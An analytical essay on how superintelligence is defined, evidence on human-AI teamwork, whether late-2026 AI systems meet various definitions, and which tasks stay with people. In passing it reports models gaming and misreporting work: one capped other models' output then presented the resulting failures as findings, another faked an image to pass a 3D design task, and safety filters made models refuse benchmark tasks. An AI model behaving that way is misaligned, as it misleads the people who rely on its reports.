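A commenter on Ngo's post pointed out that the physicist Ed Witten can answer questions about string theory in a second, using intuitions he built up over many years. Timing only his answer leaves out those years. Ngo replied that questions chosen to fit one expert's past work are an unfair test, and that a month of original research already counts as a one-month task. Another commenter noted that mastering a field, such as surgery or higher mathematics, takes longer than a year, so an AI that could do every existing job but could not learn a new profession might pass the one-year test. Splitting the work doesn't help much, since eight people can't each do one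 year of a surgeon's eight-year training and pool the result.

*From AGI to ASI* sets a lower bar, though still a very high one. A superintelligence must reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and cultural resources of 2010. It must also finish sooner, "say by a factor of 10 or more", so a decade's work would take it a year at most.

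Ten thousand people working for ten years put in 100,000 person-years, and ninety thousand put in 900,000. Over forty-year careers, that is between 2,500 and 22,500 working lives spent on one problem, about the effort of an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. Ngo's bar of eight billion person-years is thousands of times higher. The practical gap is smaller than that ratio suggests, because most people could add little to a proof in number theory, and everyone would have one year instead of ten.

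The imagined group is better than any real one, because the paper takes the best that people recruited from the whole human population could hypothetically achieve, whether through their best individual or a team of the ideal size. This answers Bostrom's old objection that organisations do worse than a single brain at many tasks, since the group can give those tasks to its most capable member. It also makes the test impossible to run. At $100,000 per expert per year, even the smallest qualifying group would cost $10 billion for one task. Anyone applying the standard would have to estimate what such a group could do, perhaps from what research fields and companies have achieved.

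### Why 2010?

Human performance improves with better tools, textbooks and education. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task. According to *From AGI to ASI*, allowing the group only 2010 technology and ten years rules this out, because the group could not build a superintelligence within those limits.

AI can also raise the human standard by teaching. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe an experiment in which researchers extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself. They selected concepts missing from the record of human games and taught them to four elite grandmasters, who then performed better on their own. Unless the human standard is fixed at a particular date, each such success would make superintelligence slightly harder to reach.

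With a fixed date, however, the standard drifts away from the people an AI would actually face. A system could outperform the experts of 2010 and still lose to a present-day company that uses AI throughout its work. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the humans in a comparison should have tools, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, they would rather compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative. The 2010 baseline is better for a stable definition, but questions about who would win a contest call for a comparison with people using the tools they have at the time.

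### The "human obsolescence" test

*From AGI to ASI* also considers a test that doesn't require specifying a date. A system would count as superintelligent if it performed virtually as well alone as with a large group of humans. If adding people didn't improve its performance, they would have no cognitive work left to contribute.

The paper rejects this definition for two reasons. First, it sets a higher bar than outperforming unaided people, possibly much higher if AI keeps amplifying what people can do. A machine could be far ahead of any unaided group while people working with it still noticed things it missed. Second, the name could mislead readers into thinking that people would be obsolete. Even if people could no longer improve a powerful system's work, they would still be needed to direct it towards results they find useful and worthwhile.

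The first reason is about where to draw a line. The second is a good reason to avoid the word "obsolescence", but it is weaker as an objection to the test itself, because the test measures only whether people improve performance on a given task, no matter who chose the task.

### Do people add anything to a stronger machine?

Chess has the longest record on this question. Garry Kasparov, who lost to Deep Blue in 1997, introduced "advanced chess" the following year, in which players use engines to extend their own analysis. Freestyle tournaments later allowed any mixture of people and programs, and the mixed teams became known as centaurs. *The centaur programmer* (2023) recounts that people expected computers to beat chess champions at an open tournament in 2005, but mixed teams unexpectedly beat the computers. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that centaurs outperformed both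 the best humans and the best machines in the freestyle events of 2005 to 2008.

The evidence from move quality is more mixed. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to grade 850 freestyle performances and a similar number by computers alone from the same years. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move, but on average error per move they came out slightly behind the computers. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the freestyle teams, because the strongest computer results on that measure came from matches with more thinking time. The teams' advantage over computers alone was probably real, but smaller than its later fame suggests.

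In ordinary chess, teams of humans and computers did not keep their advantage over computers alone. Marginal Revolution explained in *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) that the human's job had usually been to decide which engine to trust when engines disagreed. Engines then became so strong that it no longer made sense for a human to do this. Choosing between engines matters again because they now work on different principles, but a program makes the choice.

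Correspondence chess may be an exception. Its players have far more time per move and may use engines. Jon Edwards, the 32nd world correspondence champion, wrote in American Chess Magazine (2023) that the best players still do not let their computers choose the moves. He gave the example of a strong bishop move that engines missed even in deep searches because it appeared to lose a piece. But such finds now rarely decide games, because nearly every game is a draw, as in noughts and crosses. Records from CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, show that draws rose from 75% of games in the 25th world championship to 93.4% in the 30th. In the 32nd, which Edwards won, 17 of 136 games had a winner, and one player lost 13 of them.

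Humans may still have useful knowledge that a stronger machine lacks. Shoresh paired a strong chess engine with Maia, a program trained to imitate human players, and found that the pair had high potential to beat either program alone. The result shows that human-like play contains something the engine lacks, but a person may be unable to tell when to use it.

### Evidence from other tasks

Outside chess, researchers distinguish *augmentation*, in which a person does better with AI than without it, from *synergy*, in which the pair does better than either does alone. Only synergy shows that the stronger partner gained from the weaker one.

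*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, human-AI combinations beat humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) but did worse than the better partner alone by 0.23. When the human was the stronger partner, the combination beat the human alone by 0.46, but when the AI was stronger, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

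Two tasks from one set of experiments show how this happens:

| Task | AI alone | Human alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

If the human and the AI made their mistakes independently, and a referee always knew which of them to believe, the pair would be wrong only when both were. It would score about 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds, so both tasks left room for synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves or the AI. On the birds, people judged this well enough to bring the pair close to the referee's score, but on the reviews they were wrong more often than right when they overruled the AI.

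The room for synergy shrinks as the AI improves. If the AI were right 99% of the time and the human 55%, someone who always picked the right answer when the two disagreed could improve on the AI's accuracy by only about half a percentage point. A person who reversed the AI's yes-or-no answers in a random 2% of cases would lower accuracy by about two points.

Newer studies show the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on generative AI, almost none of which were in their earlier collection. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also tested AI alone, the pair did worse than the better partner alone by 0.35. This loss is larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so it is not good evidence that teamwork is getting worse. The researchers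 checked only small samples of the agents' work, and experiments that test AI alone may differ from the rest.

Better-designed teamwork might reduce the losses. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that most of the experiments left out features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether their answers were right. Experiments that gave this feedback showed somewhat higher synergy. AI explanations were associated with gains when participants also got feedback, and with losses when they did not. In the 2026 analysis, pairs did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task. Neither finding establishes cause and effect.

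These results apply only partly to superintelligence. In more than 95% of the combinations in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. An AI that made the final decision itself could ignore unhelpful advice, so it would lose little except time by consulting people. The experiments are therefore mainly evidence about letting the weaker partner decide. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists ways this goes wrong, including people rejecting correct recommendations because they are hard to understand and becoming less vigilant after a long run of accurate ones. Both problems would probably get worse with a machine far more capable than its supervisors. There may still be legal, ethical or safety reasons to let people make the final decision, but accuracy scores don't measure those benefits.

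### Better, faster and cheaper

A machine can do a task better than people without doing it faster or more cheaply. Burnell and colleagues propose measuring speed separately from ability, partly because speed depends on hardware. In their example, a system that fixes a coding bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours, even if both fixes are equally good. Vaccaro and colleagues put gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality on one scale, but they caution that these gains are not interchangeable in practice.

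Definitions differ in how they treat speed and cost. Ngo puts a time limit on the humans but not on the AI, and ignores how many copies of the AI are running. Ngo expects that an AI able to do a task will almost always need only a negligible share of the world's computing power. *From AGI to ASI* requires a tenfold speed advantage but sets no budget. In the long-running survey of AI researchers, respondents estimate when machines will do every task "better and more cheaply", with no mention of speed.

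Requiring an AI to be faster than humans creates further exceptions. A trial that follows patients for ten years takes ten years, however intelligent the AI running it is. The AI might predict the result early, but predicting the result is a different task from running the trial.

Whether an AI is cheap depends on which humans it is compared with. A system that cost $1 billion per problem would be cheaper than ten thousand experts at $10 billion, but far too expensive for translating a contract. The first superintelligence could therefore be worth running on only a few very large problems, though that might change quickly. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that better hardware and algorithms cut the computing cost of a given AI task by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The estimate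 assumes that recent trends continue, and it applies to what today's systems can do. More advanced systems might need much more computing power.

Unequal budgets can also distort comparisons between AI systems, because a developer can often raise a score by spending more. To guard against this, Chojecki's scale records the money, computing time and human minutes used to produce each result, and the rules for counting them stay fixed while systems are being compared.

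## Have the AI systems of 2026 already met the definition?

In July 2026 the economics writer Noah Smith wrote on his blog Noahpinion that AGI or ASI, "or whatever you want to call it, is certainly here". His main evidence came from mathematics. An AI model had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra, and the mathematician Terence Tao had used AI to help understand the solution. Smith accepts that people still do some mental tasks better than AI, but argues that these advantages tend to disappear almost as quickly as people can identify them.

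Smith quotes the investor Clifford Sosin, who also believes that superintelligence has arrived. As a test, Sosin suggests talking for an hour to Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, then to your ten smartest friends, and asking which is smarter. Sosin has no doubt that the answer will be the model, but is puzzled by how "incremental" the result has been. Sosin sees excellent code and a "startling range" of tasks at which AI beats people, but no sudden explosion of progress.

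An hour's conversation favours the things models do best, such as recalling facts from many fields and quickly answering self-contained questions. It can't show whether a model could run a project for three months and notice in the sixth week that the plan was wrong. Ten clever friends are also a much lower standard than the best person in each field, and a "startling range" of tasks is fewer than nearly all of them. The lack of an explosion may mean that superintelligence matters less than people expected, as Sosin concludes, or that it hasn't arrived. Smith's point about vanishing advantages is partly a forecast, since some of those advantages remain today.

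### The strongest results

Mathematics has produced more evidence for Smith's side since July. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). It therefore solved or made progress on only about 9% of them, but these were research problems, on which professional mathematicians often make no progress either.

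*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, which djbinder posted on LessWrong in December 2026, allows a better comparison with the human record. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. djbinder found no support for the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, like the one that disproved the Jacobian conjecture. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

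AI has thus helped to resolve more famous open problems in months than the entire profession did in decades. But this count includes only questions that people had already posed, and it leaves out other parts of a mathematician's work, such as deciding which new questions are worth asking.

AI systems have comparable achievements in computing. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how long certain logic problems must take to solve, with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). According to *From AGI to ASI*, AI systems have also translated Bun, a software project of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, with a draft repair for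 each. Yet the paper describes current models as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough" to be even AGI.

### Have the weaknesses of January 2026 gone away?

The policy writer Dean Ball argued that Claude Opus 4.5, then one of Anthropic's newest models, basically met OpenAI's definition of AGI. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, disagreed in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, because people could do useful cognitive work that the model could not, such as managing a profitable vending machine. Cotra doubted that better prompts or supporting software would be enough to fix this. Agents lagged behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory, and Cotra thought this explained why they beat experts at one-shot tasks but did worse at open-ended, long-term projects.

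Running a vending machine is only one task, but Cotra's explanation implies that AI will also struggle with other long, open-ended work. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on such work, using 240 real projects from the freelance platform Upwork, including animations, architectural plans and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

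The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index first appeared. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%. Anthropic has released newer models, which may do better. The sixfold rise in less than a year supports Smith's view that the gaps are closing quickly, but Fable 5 still fails about five projects in six, which supports Cotra's view that the gaps remain.

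This 15.8% is not comparable to OpenAI's 9% in mathematics. Professionals had already completed every freelance project, so people score 100% by design and an AI scoring 15.8% is behind them. On the mathematics problems, almost any progress was beyond what people had achieved, so an AI can be ahead of humans with a score of only 9%.

The freelance results also suggest that Cotra's explanation is incomplete. A professional hired for a day and a half relies on years of practice and has little time to learn on the job, so poor on-the-job learning can't be the main reason AI fails such projects. Scale Labs found that 45.6% of the early failures involved poor-quality work and 35.7% involved incomplete work, with some projects in both groups. Length doesn't explain the failures either, since the Center for AI Safety found that success rates do not fall as the time a human needs rises. Models can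 finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they cannot transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

In software, a task's length is a better guide to its difficulty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. By May 2026 the longest horizon was 16 hours, but the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus stressed in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this figure was for a 50% success rate and covered only software tasks. At an 80% success rate, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about four hours, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

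METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

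Time horizons are shorter in companies' own records than in METR's tests. Naam estimates from the records that agents reach 80% success only on tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools. Part of the difference arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster. But Naam calculates that horizons projected from benchmarks are 33 to 41 times as long as those in the companies' data, so the experts' greater speed can't explain the whole difference.

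Performance on OpenAI's own research tasks is nevertheless improving. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

AI research is also the task that Good's 1965 argument depends on. A METR investigation discussed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* found that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but Naam cites economists who find that higher spending appears to explain much of the acceleration. Even if METR is right, the result doesn't show that AI outperforms human researchers, because a good assistant could also double a team's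 speed. OpenAI says people are still central to its research.

### Ordinary office work

AI models fail at some work that most organisations would consider routine. Staff at Epoch AI, a research group, gave models tasks they regularly do themselves, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. On every task, the work would have needed revision or been unacceptable from an employee.

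In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped the length of other models' output so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In another task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graph despite receiving many examples of Epoch's house style. But Hong and colleagues had to drop a simpler charting task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch has now partly automated that work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that neither of those newer models, nor any of the four others tested, met the employee standard.

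Models also get simple facts wrong, including facts about voting that a careful election clerk should nearly always get right. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports a test of seven chatbots before the US midterm elections. In October, 14% of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in ten for ChatGPT and one in three for Claude. Anthropic replied that part of the test used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive, but the nonprofit that ran the test says it got comparable results on the web.

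### Why do tests of professional work disagree?

Two recent tests that include legal work produced very different scores. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* sets multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting, and Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5%. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers eleven fields chosen for their commercial value, and the best model scores 12%. Every model scored zero in law, according to Tamindir's Turkish news article *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026).

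One likely reason is how much of the work the test-writer has already done. In the GDPx finance tasks, for example, an agent has to find what it needs among thousands of files. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed an earlier version of Mercor's test, the Remote Labor Index and OpenAI's GDPval. It concluded that the tasks in all three were well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores would not mean AI could take over whole professions.

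Another reason is that automated graders accept work that people would reject. METR found in March 2026 that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that pass a popular benchmark's automatic tests. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for its freelance projects, and it passed 17.9% of the work by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human judges passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom instead of rendering it from its crude 3D model. A judge has to inspect the 3D file to catch this, and today's AI agents are weak at operating 3D software.

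Low scores can also understate ability. Tamindir reports that SemiAnalysis believes safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on GDPx. If the three fields in which the filters operated were excluded, GPT-6 Astra would move from third place to first. A model that refuses a task has failed it, but might be able to do the task if its developer allowed it.

### Why are AI's abilities so uneven?

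Much of the pattern arises because computers can check some kinds of answers and not others. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a problem many times, something scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to use the methods that worked. A program can check a mathematical proof or run code quickly and cheaply, so a developer can repeat this cycle on a huge scale. Developers can't do the same for choosing a new research direction, because the result may take years to appear and experts may disagree about whether it was a success.

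In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. The results in mathematics and METR's judgment tasks fit this description. But AI is also improving at open-ended tasks. Its success rate on the freelance projects, which human judges assess as a whole without an automatic answer key, rose from 2.5% to 15.8%. The gap can still grow if AI improves faster at verifiable tasks.

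Training data is a second cause. Models first learn from recorded material, which includes vast amounts of published mathematics and code, but much professional skill was never written down. Narayanan's keynote in AI as Normal Technology lists this tacit knowledge, in fields such as medicine and law, among the barriers to using AI. Recorded material also goes out of date, so models can get questions about polling places and deadlines wrong unless they look up the current answer.

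Cotra's two weaknesses, memory and learning on the job, are a third cause. A model normally stops changing when its training ends. During a task it can use whatever text fits in its working memory, and it can save notes for later, but reading notes is different from having practised. An employee who has made fifty charts for the same editor, by contrast, no longer needs the style guide. Narayanan argues that people also understand a problem better as they work on it, so they can sleep on it and solve it more efficiently the next day, and that today's AI systems cannot do this.

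Hendrycks and colleagues tested this kind of memory by checking, for example, whether a system could remember the gist of a story or keep applying a user's corrections without reminders. GPT-5 scored zero in 2025, and later models may do better. But Narayanan's remarks are from July 2026, and in Epoch's autumn tests models were still weak at picking up patterns from examples.

Developers' priorities also affect which tasks a model does well. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that, on an index combining many benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 and set a record in mathematics, but trails it in software engineering by 164 to 167. If each model has different gaps, a group of models could cover more tasks than any one of them, but not the tasks at which they all fail.

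### Which definitions do today's systems meet?

| Definition | Met by the public systems of late 2026? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Super Intelligence" in the US executive order | Yes | It requires no comparison with people |
| Superintelligence in a single domain | Yes | Chess programs have qualified for years |
| AGI: a typical person, on most cognitive tasks | Arguably | It depends on how much weight learning over weeks or months receives |
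| AGI in OpenAI's charter: most economically valuable work | No | Agents complete few freelance projects to a professional standard, and much valuable work is physical |
| Bostrom, 2014: virtually all domains of interest | No, on most readings | Design, planning and long projects are exceptions too important to ignore |
| Bostrom, 1998: the best human brains in practically every field | No | Models fall short of ordinary professionals in several fields |
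| Future of Life Institute: all humans, on essentially all cognitive tasks | No | The same |
| *From AGI to ASI*: large groups of experts, on virtually all tasks | No | The same |

The case that AGI has arrived is stronger than the failures above suggest, because nearly all of those tests compare AI with professionals. A typical adult who had never used design software would also fail to produce a client-ready 3D model of a ring. On most desk work that takes a typical person an hour, today's models probably do at least as well. But a typical adult could learn the software over several months, and a definition that counts what people can learn to do would favour humans. Narayanan accepts that AGI is already here in a different sense, namely that existing models could transform the economy over a couple of decades even if they never improved.

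Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence best supports Smith and Sosin's case. If "humans" means typical people and each domain counts as a whole, models already greatly exceed human performance in mathematics, programming and knowledge of most academic subjects. But the definition requires this in "virtually all" domains. A system could meet that requirement and still lose at an obscure parlour game, but not if it were poor at planning projects or judging whether experiments have worked, because these skills are part of a great many jobs.

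These answers apply to systems that outsiders can test. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who observes that AI companies have more powerful models they have not released. OpenAI's October mathematics results came from one of them. Further proofs from such a model would extend a lead AI already has. To meet the stricter definitions, the model would also have to do well at the open-ended work that public models fail at.

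## Which tasks would stay with people because a human is part of the task?

Better models could fix most of the failures that keep today's AI systems from meeting the stricter definitions of superintelligence. But some tasks would stay with people even if an AI had no weaknesses, because they count as done only if a person does them. A patient's consent to an operation, a jury's verdict and a coffee from a friendly barista all fit this description to some degree. They require a person for different reasons, which affect how easily that requirement could change.

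| What keeps the task with people | Examples | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| A human is part of what is done | Consenting to one's own surgery, being someone's parent, winning a human chess title | Nothing, although people could stop caring about the task |
| A law or public decision reserves it | Serving on a jury, voting, taking professional liability | A new law |
| Customers prefer a person | Serving coffee, teaching, making art | A change of taste, or a large enough gap in price or quality |

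### Tasks that include a human by definition

Suppose an AI knows a patient's history and values so well that it can always predict whether the patient would agree to an operation. If a surgeon operates because of a correct prediction, the patient still has not consented. A law could let the AI sign the form, as parents already can for small children, but then the AI would be deciding for the patient, who still would not have consented.

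Parenthood is a role as well as a lot of work. An AI might be better than any parent at teaching a child to read, spotting a fever early or staying patient at three in the morning. Nannies and grandparents already do the same work, sometimes better than the parents, without becoming the child's mother or father. Courts can transfer the role through adoption, but they do not simply give a child to whoever is best at childcare.

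Chess engines have been stronger than any human player for about two decades, yet people still compete for the world championship. If the organisers let engines enter, an engine would win, but the title would no longer be the one that players compete for now. By definition, a machine can't win the human title, but the title's value depends on people continuing to care who the best human player is.

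### Does "outperform" apply to these tasks?

The word "outperform" does not apply to a patient's own consent, because an AI cannot attempt to give it. If "all tasks" included consent and counted it as something humans do better, no system could ever meet the definition, however capable it was. But leaving out every task with a human role would exclude too much, since parents and jurors also do a lot of work that an AI might do better.

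In their long-running survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues tell respondents to ignore only the aspects of a task for which being human is intrinsically advantageous. For jury service, this excludes being accepted onto the jury. A machine would still have to be better than people at the rest of a juror's job, including remembering testimony, weighing evidence and arguing with the other jurors.

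This division works well when the quality of the result doesn't depend on who produced it. It is harder to apply to sitting with a dying patient. If the patient takes comfort from another person's choice to be there, ignoring the advantage of being human leaves out most of the task.

Respondents could therefore read the clause narrowly, as excluding little besides jury service, or broadly, as also excluding much of nursing, teaching and therapy. On the broad reading, machines have far less to master before they can do "every task". The survey's forecasts do not show which reading respondents used.

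### Work that the law reserves for people

A legislature could put an AI on a jury, although in some countries this would require changing the constitution. Whether it should depends on why the law reserves the task for people. Licensing rules for doctors and engineers exist largely to protect the public from bad work, so the argument for them weakens if AI becomes more reliable than licensed professionals. Juries and elections would still need people even if an AI could judge guilt more accurately or pick better ministers, because a jury puts ordinary citizens between the accused and the state, and an election lets citizens choose who governs them.

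Clients hire professionals partly for the quality of their work and partly to have someone to hold responsible. McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, use the term "accountability labor" for work that clients value because the worker bears the risk of being wrong. Their examples include lawyers, physicians, financial advisers and licensed engineers. They argue that AI cannot replace these workers just by matching their output, because it would also have to take on legal and moral liability. Where regulators require a licensed human to take responsibility for work done by AI, people will keep some of this work regardless of the economics.

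A developer or insurer could take on part of this responsibility without any AI becoming a legal person, by paying compensation for bad advice much as a carmaker pays for faulty brakes. A company cannot so easily take the place of an individual who has a strong reason to check the work because they might lose a licence or go to prison.

However, the law protects the role, not the number of people who fill it. Suppose an engineer who used to design and approve ten bridges a year now approves 200 designs by an AI. The same number of bridges then needs a twentieth as many engineers, and each engineer has about one working day per bridge. McGurk and Khachaturov name "liability laundering" as the main risk for accountability labor. It could happen here because the engineer who signs takes the blame for mistakes they had little chance of finding.

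### Do customers want a person?

The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?* (2026), describes a *relational sector* of goods and services whose value depends partly on a human having provided them. He introduces it with the example of Starbucks, which spent years automating its coffee-making and cutting staff, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. In Lichtenberg's *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason* (2026), Imas calls artists and performers "red herrings" and points instead to nurses, teachers, therapists, childcare workers and hospitality staff, whose sectors he says already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States.

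A job can count as relational even if only part of it is. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas described a doctor whose work is all automated except delivering the diagnosis and supporting the patient. If patients would pay more to have a person do that part, Imas would count the whole job as relational.

Imas expects this sector to grow because cheap automated goods leave people with more money, and richer people spend it differently. He cites Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute over 75% of past shifts between sectors to rising incomes and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the ratio was much larger for in-person dining, entertainment and education.

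Spending data cannot show why people bought these things. No machine can yet run a good restaurant or school, so rich households may be paying for quality that only people can provide for now. The Starbucks example is ambiguous too, because the company brought back ceramic cups and comfortable seats along with the staff. Imas accepts that the right data do not exist, and in the Patel interview suggested asking customers how much they would pay for a fully automated service and for the same service with a person doing one step.

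In the same interview, the economist Philip Trammell doubted that human services will take a growing share of spending. He imagined a Mongolian centuries ago predicting that rich descendants would tire of horses, yogurt and yurts and spend all their money on singers. Instead, people invented many other things to buy, and the share they spend on singers has stayed negligible. Imas replies in the essay that the relational sector includes much more than performers and could remain a substantial part of the economy even if the share of income going to wages falls. People might also keep some work through comparative advantage, even if customers don't prefer them, by doing tasks for which they give up less other output than AI would.

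### An auction of art prints and a market for computer games

Imas and Graelin Mandel tested whether people value human work differently by collecting real bids for physical art prints described as involving different amounts of AI. They told some bidders that their print was the only copy and others that it was one of many. Being the only copy raised the value of human-made work by 44% and that of AI-generated work by 21%. Imas and Mandel conclude that AI involvement makes a work seem reproducible, regardless of how many copies exist.

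These percentages measure how much exclusivity adds to the value of each kind of print, not how much more people pay for human work in general. If both prints were worth $100 as one of many copies, the only copy of the human-made print would be worth $144, which is 19% more than the $121 for the only copy of the AI print.

Imas gave Patel a slightly different account, in which it made "no difference" to the value of the AI print whether there was one copy or 500. That conflicts with the 21% in the essay, though in both versions exclusivity added more value to the human-made print. Imas also said that people valued a unique human-made print much more than a unique AI one.

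Conlon and Schwardmann's *Creative destruction* (2026) found no such preference in a market for computer games. Its three studies involved 1,025 participants and more than 1,600 games. In the first study, each participant improved a plain game resembling Tetris, Pong or another classic by giving an AI coding agent three rounds of instructions, testing the game between rounds. For comparison, an AI model gave the same agent one set of instructions and never tested the result.

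Participants then stated the most they would pay to play a redesigned game for at least a minute instead of the plain one, under payment rules that gave them a reason to answer honestly. On average they offered $0.47 for games designed by the AI alone and $0.37 for games designed by people, so a human-designed game would have needed a premium of more than a quarter to match the AI's.

Professionals also did worse than the AI, but by a smaller margin than amateurs. In the second study, 180 people with creative jobs, including 51 from the games industry, designed games in the same way. Buyers in the third study offered 0.16 standard deviations less for these games than for the AI's. The gap for the amateurs in the first study was 0.31. Both groups had expected to beat the AI, the amateurs by 9 cents and the professionals by 17.

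This is evidence against the idea that people will keep creative work because of their better taste, but the task was narrow. The professionals had a few minutes and a chat box instead of weeks and their usual tools. The AI's instructions averaged 235 words, against 89 for professionals and 60 for amateurs, so it may have won partly by producing more ideas in the time available. It might not have that advantage in a large project that needs months of testing.

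Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether buyers prefer human designers as such by telling some buyers who had designed each game and leaving others uninformed. Across the studies, the AI's advantage was 6.8 cents among uninformed buyers and 6.0 cents among informed ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Informed buyers later remembered the designer correctly for 92.8% of games, so they had noticed the labels. Telling them that their money would go to the human designer made no clear difference either.

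### Can both experiments be right?

One difference is that a print is something to own and show to visitors, and its buyer may enjoy having the only copy. Buyers of the games played one for about a minute and then moved on, and nobody offered them the only copy. If much of the appeal of human work comes from exclusivity, as Imas argues, that appeal had little chance to show up in the game market.

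An AI agent wrote all the code for the human-designed games, so they were also partly AI-made. McGurk and Khachaturov describe a paper by Mandel and Imas in which even minimal AI involvement sharply lowered the value of artwork. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* also reports that people were still biased against AI-labelled art when AI had only assisted a human. Buyers may therefore have seen every game as an AI product, even when a person had designed it.

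This can be only part of the explanation. Columbia Business School reports experiments in which people valued art made jointly by humans and AI less than art made by humans alone, but more than art made by AI alone. If the same were true of games, the labels should have given the human designers at least a small advantage.

The Columbia experiments also found that people valued human-made art more highly when they had AI art in mind, but not when they judged it without reference to AI. This does not help explain why game buyers showed no clear preference, because the label on every human-designed game mentioned AI and many buyers saw games of both kinds.

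Buyers also knew nothing about the people who designed the games, except that they were other participants. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that knowing a particular designer might create a preference that a label does not. Someone who would pay nothing extra for a stranger's game might pay a lot for one a friend made.

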